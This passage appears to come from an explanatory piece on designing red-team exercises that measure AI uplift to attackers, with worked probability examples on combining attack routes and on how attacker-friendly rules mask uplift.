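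Organizers may also have tested only one way of attacking. Suppose the corrected chance of success is 6% for the route in the exercise, and attackers have two other routes that each work 5% of the time. If they try all three and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 15%.

An exercise that favors the attacker can make AI look less dangerous than it is. Suppose the rules are so generous to red that it wins 95% of runs without AI and 98% with it. The apparent uplift is only three percentage points, because red had little room to improve. Under realistic rules, AI might raise red's chance from 3% to 6%, which would double the number of successful attacks. To measure uplift, organizers should adjust the difficulty until red without AI wins some runs and loses many, then give half the red teams AI and keep everything else the same.
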